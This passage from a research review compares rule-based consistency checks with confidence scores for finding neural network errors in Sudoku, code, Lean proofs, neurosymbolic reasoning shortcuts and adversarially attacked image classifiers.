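| Agreement with five other programs from the same model | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The model's own rating of the line | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Probe on a model with 7 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Token probability was only slightly better than chance for Qwen, although the other scores did much better. Oh and colleagues' probe showed the same pattern on Sudoku. Here the probe worked even on programs written by GPT-4o, whose hidden states were unavailable. It instead used the hidden states of a small open model that had read the finished code.

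The probes did less well on unfamiliar kinds of code. When Gros and Devanbu trained them only on self-contained exercises and tested them on functions from popular GitHub projects, the AUROC dropped to between 0.57 and 0.66. Agreement between samples scored higher, at 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for Qwen.

Two features of the experiment make these numbers hard to compare with the Sudoku results. It pools lines from correct and incorrect programs, so a score that only separates the two kinds of program can do well without locating the errors. It is also less certain which lines are wrong than which digits are wrong, because programmers can often fix the same fault in different places. Some programs also needed extensive changes, and the patches that models wrote for GPT-4o's failed programs replaced 39% of the tokens on average.

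Confidence also poorly predicts whether a program as a whole is wrong. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 scores on four open models with seven to eight billion parameters. The best score for each combination of model and test set had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70, and which score was best varied across combinations.

Averaging confidence over a long program can hide a few uncertain tokens. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) therefore proposes averaging only the tokens with the highest entropy. Rathnasuriya and Yang similarly looked at only the least confident tenth of the tokens. On HumanEval+, this widened the gap between CodeLlama's correct and incorrect programs from 0.006 to 0.052. But the programs' scores also varied more, so the gap grew only from about 0.5 to 0.65 standard deviations.

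On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks that make heavy use of software libraries, the relationship between confidence and correctness was reversed for two of the models. CodeLlama solved 6.5% of the tasks and QwenCoder 8.2%, so a random tenth of each model's programs would have included about seven correct ones for CodeLlama and nine for QwenCoder. The most confident tenth included none for either model.

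*AdaDec* (2025) reports more favourable evidence. It compares failed programs with a reference solution and finds that token entropy correlates strongly with the points where they diverge. At these points the right token is often the model's second choice. However, 87% of the divergences are at the start of a line, where a programmer often has several valid ways to continue. High entropy there may reflect this choice as well as a mistake, so the result doesn't contradict the low AUROC for lines that needed repair.

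Neither Gros and Devanbu nor Rathnasuriya and Yang compare confidence scores with warnings from a compiler or type checker. Both studies use tests to define which programs are wrong, so the tests catch every faulty program by definition. The experiments can therefore show how much of the tests' information a confidence score recovers, but not whether it finds errors that the tests miss.

Tests and scores can still complement each other, because a failed test shows that a program has an error and a score can suggest where it is. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), probes could rank the likely faulty lines within programs already known to be wrong. But when faulty lines were rare, no cut-off gave a good balance of precision and recall. A programmer who knows that a program has failed doesn't need a cut-off, and can start with the most suspicious line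 and work down the list.

### Steps in mathematical proofs

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its rules are exact, but most proofs are in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them before Lean can check anything. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use it to find the first wrong step in such a proof. Their method has four stages:

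1. A language model splits the proof into small inferences and records what each one assumes and concludes.
2. The model gives each inference a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the program selects the earliest one above 0.6, together with a few before it.
3. The model translates the selected inferences into Lean and checks whether each translation has the same meaning as the original.
4. The program searches for a Lean proof of the statement or, if the inference looks wrong, for a proof that it is false.

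A failed search counts as inconclusive, since a true statement can be hard to prove. The usual order is to check the rules first and then use confidence. This works in Sudoku because checking the rules takes little computation, so a program can find all the clashes and then rank the cells. Checking a proof in Lean takes a lot of computation, so a rough score has to come first to narrow down the places to look.

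Wang and colleagues tested the method on 350 proofs of olympiad problems. The table shows how often each version either found the first wrong step or correctly accepted the proof.

| Version | With GPT-5.4 | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The model judges the whole proof directly | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| The model judges small inferences, without Lean | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Full method | 81.4% | 74.0% |
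| Full method with a looser check on the translations | 70.9% | 70.9% |

Lean added eight percentage points for the stronger model and three for the weaker one, which gained much more from splitting the proof into small inferences. With looser checks on the translations, both models did slightly worse than without Lean. A translation can leave out an assumption or weaken a claim, and Lean may then prove a statement that is not in the original proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition.

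This experiment uses the model's verdict as its baseline, so it doesn't show how Lean compares with token probabilities. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested token probabilities on arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced a correct intermediate result with a wrong one and let the model continue. No reported score based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.70 for telling the altered problems from the intact ones, and some were at 0.50. A linear probe on the hidden states exceeded 0.98 in all five models tested.

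These scores measured how confident the model was after the error, not how much probability it gave to the wrong number. The experiment therefore shows that a mistake in one step needn't lower the model's confidence at later steps. It also shows a limit of probes, since the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong.

### What differs between the tasks

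The tasks vary in how many errors break a rule, how many elements a violation involves and what researchers compared the rules with.

| Task | Errors that break a rule | Elements in a typical violation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku with correct clues | All, at least at the level of the grid | Three or four cells | Highest probability |
| Traffic video | Unknown | Two or three boxes, or one vehicle over several frames | Ten most confident errors per rule |
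| Road scenes | Unknown | Two labels for most rules, up to 15 for others | Repairs with and without confidence |
| Relations in photographs | Few | One relation | Unaided network |
| Labels at two levels | At most 7 to 17% of wrong specific labels | Two labels | Network trained to detect errors |
| Programs with tests | All, by definition | The whole program | Token probabilities, samples, ratings and probes |
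| Proofs with Lean | Unknown | One inference | Verdict of a language model |

Sudoku is unusual because its rules are complete and each violation involves only a few cells. The other tasks have at most one of these advantages. A failed test can reveal almost any kind of programming error but doesn't show where in the program it is, while the rules for relations in photographs identify a single element but apply to few errors. Hu and colleagues' result therefore depends on a combination of properties that is rare outside puzzles.

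The comparison depends on the choice of confidence score as well as the rules. On Qwen's programs, replacing the lowest token probability with a probe raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.83 without any rule or test at the time of use. A rule check that beats the simplest confidence score might therefore lose to a better score from the same network. None of these studies counts how many errors the rules and the confidence score both catch, so the confident mistakes in traffic video are the clearest evidence outside Sudoku that rules find errors that a check for low confidence would miss.

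## Errors that each check misses, and what an attacker can do

A rule check misses wrong outputs that satisfy the rules, and a confidence check misses wrong outputs that the network gives a high probability. Some errors pass both checks, and an attacker can try to produce them.

### Consistent grids with wrong digits

Suppose someone swaps all the 4s with all the 7s in a solved Sudoku. The grid has nine of each, so 18 of its 81 cells are now wrong. But every row, column and box still contains each digit once, so a search for rule violations finds nothing.

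Comparing the grid with the clues can reveal the swap. A puzzle with only one solution always has a 4 or a 7 among its clues, because otherwise swapping the two digits would give a second solution. On a board with 36 clues, about eight are 4s or 7s, so the comparison finds about eight of the 18 wrong cells. Correcting those eight then creates duplicates with some of the other ten.

This works only if the clues are known. If a digit reader mistakes every handwritten 4 for a 7 and vice versa, the swapped grid is the only solution to the puzzle as read. Eight independent misreadings, each with a 1% chance, would occur together on one board in 10¹⁶, so a swap this large needs a common cause, such as a reader that has learned the wrong labels for the two digits.

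Smaller consistent errors can happen by chance. Many solved grids contain a pattern like this one, in which the two columns belong to different boxes:

| | Column 1 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 4 |

Swapping the two digits in these four cells breaks no rule. If only one of the four cells is a clue and the network misreads it as the other digit, the wrong grid fits the rules and all the clues the solver receives. The network's confidence in its reading of that one image may then be the only sign of the error.

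### Reasoning shortcuts

In some systems, a network labels the parts of an input and a program applies rules to those labels. If the training data give only the final answer, the network can learn wrong labels that still lead to the right answer. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analysed the problem systematically.

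*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small example with pictures of the digits 0 to 3. In the training data, the pictures of 0 and 3 are labelled with the sum 3, and so are the pictures of 1 and 2. Eight readings that give each picture a different digit satisfy both sums. The table shows four of them.

| Reading of the pictures of 0, 1, 2 and 3 | First sum | Second sum | Pictures read correctly |
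|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 + 3 | 1 + 2 | 4 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0 + 3 | 2 + 1 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2, 0 | 3 + 0 | 1 + 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 3, 2 | 1 + 2 | 0 + 3 | 0 |

A network that learns any of the eight readings gets every training sum right. Adding 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 to the training sums would leave only the correct reading. The standard version of the task includes every pair of digits, and *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes it as provably free of shortcuts. Sums such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 9 + 9 = 18 determine the value of each digit separately.

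Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Sudoku is an extreme case because its rules only require digits to differ. A valid grid stays valid under all 362,880 ways of renaming the nine digits, so a digit reader trained on the rules alone could not learn which shape is a 4. Labelled examples of eight digits would remove the ambiguity, since the ninth follows by elimination.

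Checking for swaps of two symbols isn't always enough. Takemura and colleagues construct a case in which no two symbols can be swapped but several can rotate. They also prove that deciding whether a set of rules allows only the intended reading is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

### How confident these systems are

In the four-picture example, the training data give no reason to prefer any of the eight readings, so a well-calibrated network would give each digit a probability of 0.25 for the picture of a 1. Networks that predict each symbol separately tend to settle on one reading instead. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) shows such a network becoming overconfident in a reading that swaps 0 and 1. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) points out that the network has no evidence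 for the reading it settles on.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) measured this overconfidence in three established methods. The networks learned to read the digits 0 to 4 from a few selected sums. All three methods got at least 90% of the sums right but fewer than half of the digits. Confidence in the sums was accurate to within about two percentage points, so it did not reveal the errors in the digits.

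Their remedy, BEARS, is an ensemble whose members must disagree. It trains the networks one after another, and each new network maximizes

log p(correct sum) + γ₁ · KL(pₜ ‖ p̄) + γ₂ · H(pₜ)

where pₜ is the new network's distribution over digits, p̄ is the average over all the networks so far, KL measures how far pₜ is from that average, and H is the entropy. The experimenters choose the weights γ₁ and γ₂. Networks that get the sums right with conflicting readings then lower the averaged confidence in the digits.

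The table shows the calibration error for the digits, in percentage points. An ordinary ensemble averages networks trained without the last two terms.

| Method | Single network | Ordinary ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 69 | 64 | 37 |
| Semantic loss | 71 | 64 | 38 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 70 | 69 | 36 |

Ordinary ensembles hardly helped, probably because their members often learned the same shortcut. This confirms the earlier concern that agreement between networks is weak evidence when they share a cause of error. BEARS roughly halved the calibration error, but it raised DeepProbLog's calibration error for the sums from 2 to 9 points. It also requires training five to ten networks, so training takes five to ten times as long.

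Better calibration alone wouldn't show that the scores locate errors, but two other results suggest that they do to some extent. Marconato and colleagues report that BEARS gave high entropy to every digit except 0, the only digit that shortcuts did not affect. They also used uncertainty to choose which coloured shapes a person should label in a puzzle about patterns. With BEARS, the network identified over 90% of the shapes' properties correctly after 50 labels. Choosing by an ordinary network's uncertainty was no better than choosing at random, and both levelled off at about 75%.

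Shortcuts become dangerous when the rules change. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop. But if a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the same network could make the car hit a pedestrian.

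The results were similar on real driving footage. DeepProbLog predicted the permitted actions fairly well, with an F1 score of 72%, but scored only 34% on the objects and conditions that determine them. Its calibration error on the objects and conditions was 84 points, which BEARS reduced to 58.

### Incomplete and mistaken rules

A symbolic check misses errors that no rule covers, and it raises false alarms when a rule is wrong. Even rare exceptions to a rule can cause most of its alarms. If 1% of outputs are correct but break the rule, and another 0.5% break it because they contain an error, two out of three alarms are false.

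Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, tested the effect of faulty rules on a network that labels pictures of animals. It has 33 labels, of which seven are species and the others are broader groups or features, such as "mammal" and "fly". One rule says that an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird. The program turns this into a penalty:

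p(flies) × p(lays eggs) × (1 − p(bird))

If the network gives the first two labels a probability of 0.9 each and "bird" only 0.2, the penalty is 0.65. If "bird" gets 0.95 instead, the penalty is 0.04. The program adds up the penalties for all the rules and rejects the picture if the total exceeds a threshold. This check therefore combines rules with confidence, but it rejects whole pictures without choosing between the conflicting labels.

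Melacci and colleagues set the threshold so that the program would reject about 10% of the pictures used for tuning. On unaltered test pictures, rejection lowered the accuracy of a network trained with the rules from 99.1% to 93.2%, counting every rejected picture as an error. Even a correct rule can cause such false alarms, because the network can name the species correctly but get one of its features wrong. The check has then found an error that doesn't affect the main answer.

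They then removed the rules about mammals, birds or both. Against attackers who didn't know the rules, larger rule sets worked better, but even the smallest was better than no check. The check still helped after they altered four rules or added four wrong ones, because the other rules partly made up for the faults.

The most harmful change made rules too permissive. For example, one rule originally required an animal with features such as black stripes and hooves to be a zebra, and the altered version also allows a tiger. The altered rule raises no new alarms but accepts more wrong answers. When the rules were faulty, the check also worked better on a network that hadn't been trained on them. One likely reason is that training on a faulty rule leads the network to make errors that the rule accepts.

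Melacci and colleagues argue that experts can write general rules with less effort than it takes to label large sets of examples, but they didn't measure this. The effort varies. Kang and colleagues' video assertions were short functions, while Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote 243 rules for road scenes and had to leave out others that the human labels contradicted.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

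Some networks become more confident the further an input is from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that this almost always happens in networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. These networks divide the input space into regions and compute a linear function in each.

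Multiplying an input x by a growing number t eventually takes it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logits are

f(tx) = t · Vx + a

where V and a are fixed for that region. The gap between the top logit and any other therefore grows in proportion to t, except in the rare case of a tie, and the softmax turns a growing gap into a probability close to 1. If there are two classes and the gap equals t, confidence is 73% at t = 1, 99.3% at t = 5 and 99.995% at t = 10. Temperature scaling only delays this, because dividing the logits by a fixed number doesn't stop the gap from growing.

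Hein and colleagues also proposed a remedy, training the network to give low confidence to inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose probability dominates far from the data.

The theorem has limited relevance to pictures because pixel values have a maximum, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence can't become arbitrarily high when inputs are bounded. The theorem is even less relevant to printed Sudoku, where an unfamiliar puzzle is just a new arrangement of digits and blanks. But it does show that ordinary training doesn't guarantee low confidence on strange inputs.

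Less extreme changes can also produce confident errors. When Marconato and colleagues tested their networks on sums of digits that had not appeared together in training, accuracy on the sums fell almost to zero, and their calibration error rose from 1 or 2 points to between 92 and 95. BEARS reduced this error to 39 points for DeepProbLog and 36 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 75 for semantic loss.

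In Kim and No's 2026 experiment, unusually long carry chains led LLaDA-8B to make confident addition errors. Gros and Devanbu's 2025 probes were worse at locating faulty lines in unfamiliar code, while checking agreement between several programs from the same model was less affected. This suggests that a detector trained on labelled errors can depend heavily on its training data, and that comparing repeated answers may be more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

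### What consistency costs an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. A person may not notice the change. The network can be highly confident in its wrong answer, so a confidence threshold is a weak defence on its own. A rule check makes the attack harder because the attacker may have to change several answers together so that they still satisfy the rules.

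In visual Sudoku, making the reader mistake a single 4 for a 7 usually leaves the puzzle without a solution. Swapping the two digits throughout the grid keeps the puzzle solvable, but the attacker has to change about eight clues. If each change independently worked 90% of the time, all eight would work only 43% of the time. The four-cell pattern can require just one change. If only one of its cells is a clue, changing that clue leaves at least one valid grid. The number of clues an attacker must change to keep the puzzle solvable therefore depends on the particular puzzle as well as the rules.

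Melacci and colleagues tested their penalty check against attackers with different knowledge. On CIFAR-100, they used the 100 ordinary classes and 20 broader groups, with rules that assign each class to a group. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained with the rules. Rejecting an altered picture counts as correct, while rejecting an unaltered one counts as an error.

| Attack | Animals, no check | Animals, with check | CIFAR-100, no check | CIFAR-100, with check |
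|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 93.2% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Attacker has only a similar network and doesn't know the rules | 76.7% | 98.3% | 51.6% | 60.2% |
| Attacker knows the network but not the rules, and aims for particular wrong labels | 18.0% | 97.3% | 28.3% | 41.1% |
| Attacker knows the network but not the rules, and accepts any wrong label | 51.1% | 66.6% | 29.6% | 37.8% |
| Attacker knows the network and the rules | 31.7% | 60.7% | 31.4% | 37.6% |

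On the animal pictures, the check caught about 93% of the successful attacks by someone who had only a similar network, and 97% of those that aimed for particular labels. It caught only about 42% when the attacker knew the rules. Keeping the rules secret wasn't a reliable defence, because the check caught only about 32% of the successes of the attack that ignored the rules and accepted any wrong label. Melacci and colleagues explain that this attack pushed pictures into regions where the network was confidently wrong but its labels agreed with one another.

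The check was much weaker on CIFAR-100. According to Melacci and colleagues, the network often gave an altered picture both a wrong class and the group that matched that class, which satisfied the rules. A rule that links two labels adds little protection if the same alteration tends to change both.

Melacci and colleagues compared the rule check with Neural Rejection, which refuses pictures that are too unlike the training examples. On animal pictures, with a network trained without rules, the two gave similar protection. Against an attacker with only a similar network, accuracy was 88.9% with the rules and 91.0% with Neural Rejection. Against an attacker with full knowledge, it was 39.3% with the rules and 37.3% with Neural Rejection. However, the rule check lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 98.6% to 92.7%, while Neural Rejection left it unchanged. They don't report a version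 that uses both.

An attacker with full knowledge could always evade the rule check if allowed to alter the picture enough. The check therefore forces the attacker to make a larger change, and how much larger depends on the rules. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) found that the increase can be close to zero. Mahmood and Elhamifar attacked three networks that label objects in photographs, using rules that connect specific labels with broader ones, such as "bicycle" with "vehicle".

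The rules exposed between 84% and 95% of the successful attacks that changed only the chosen label and held the others fixed, but none of those that also changed the broader labels where necessary to satisfy the rules. This second kind of attack succeeded on 93% to 100% of the photographs, with the same limit on how much the picture could change. The networks produced all their labels from the same picture, so one alteration could change a chain of related labels.

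### Checks that use separate models

A rule protects better when the answers it connects come from different models. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 12 types of road sign. A main network classifies the sign, while weaker models detect features such as its shape, colour and content. The rules connect their answers, for example by requiring a stop sign to be an octagon.

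The program gives each model a weight, which it learns from data, and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose the main network reports a stop sign with a weight of 2, but the shape detector finds no octagon and its rule has a weight of 3. If nothing else favours either answer, the probability of a stop sign is

e² / (e² + e³) = 0.27

so the program overrules the main network. The weights let it choose between two answers in conflict, much as confidence scores choose between clashing cells in Sudoku.

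The ordinary main network correctly identified 5% of physically altered stop signs, and the full system correctly identified 87.5%. Both got all the unaltered signs right. The test may have used as few as 40 signs, since all its accuracies are multiples of 2.5%. The gain was smaller against attacks that changed individual pixels. The table shows the results on a larger test, where "limit" means the largest permitted change to a pixel.

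| Limit on pixel changes | Main network | With rules and extra models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.38% | 98.28% |
| 4 | 67.31% | 85.39% |
| 8 | 43.13% | 71.76% |
| 16 | 13.50% | 48.89% |
| 32 | 3.63% | 26.13% |

In these tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the main network and altered the pictures to fool only that network. The extra models also received the altered pictures, but the tests don't show how the system would do against an attack designed to fool all the models together.

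Gürel and colleagues also prove a lower limit on accuracy for a simplified case with two possible answers, each correct equally often. The main network is always right on unaltered inputs and always wrong on attacked ones. There are two kinds of extra model, one whose detections imply the answer and one whose detections the answer requires, with n models of each kind. If each model supports the correct answer with probability α and gives false support with probability ε, accuracy is at least

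1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this guarantees 51% for one model of each kind and 97% for five. But the proof assumes that the models make mistakes independently. An attacker who finds one alteration that misleads several models breaks this assumption, and adding more models that fail in the same way then gives little extra protection.
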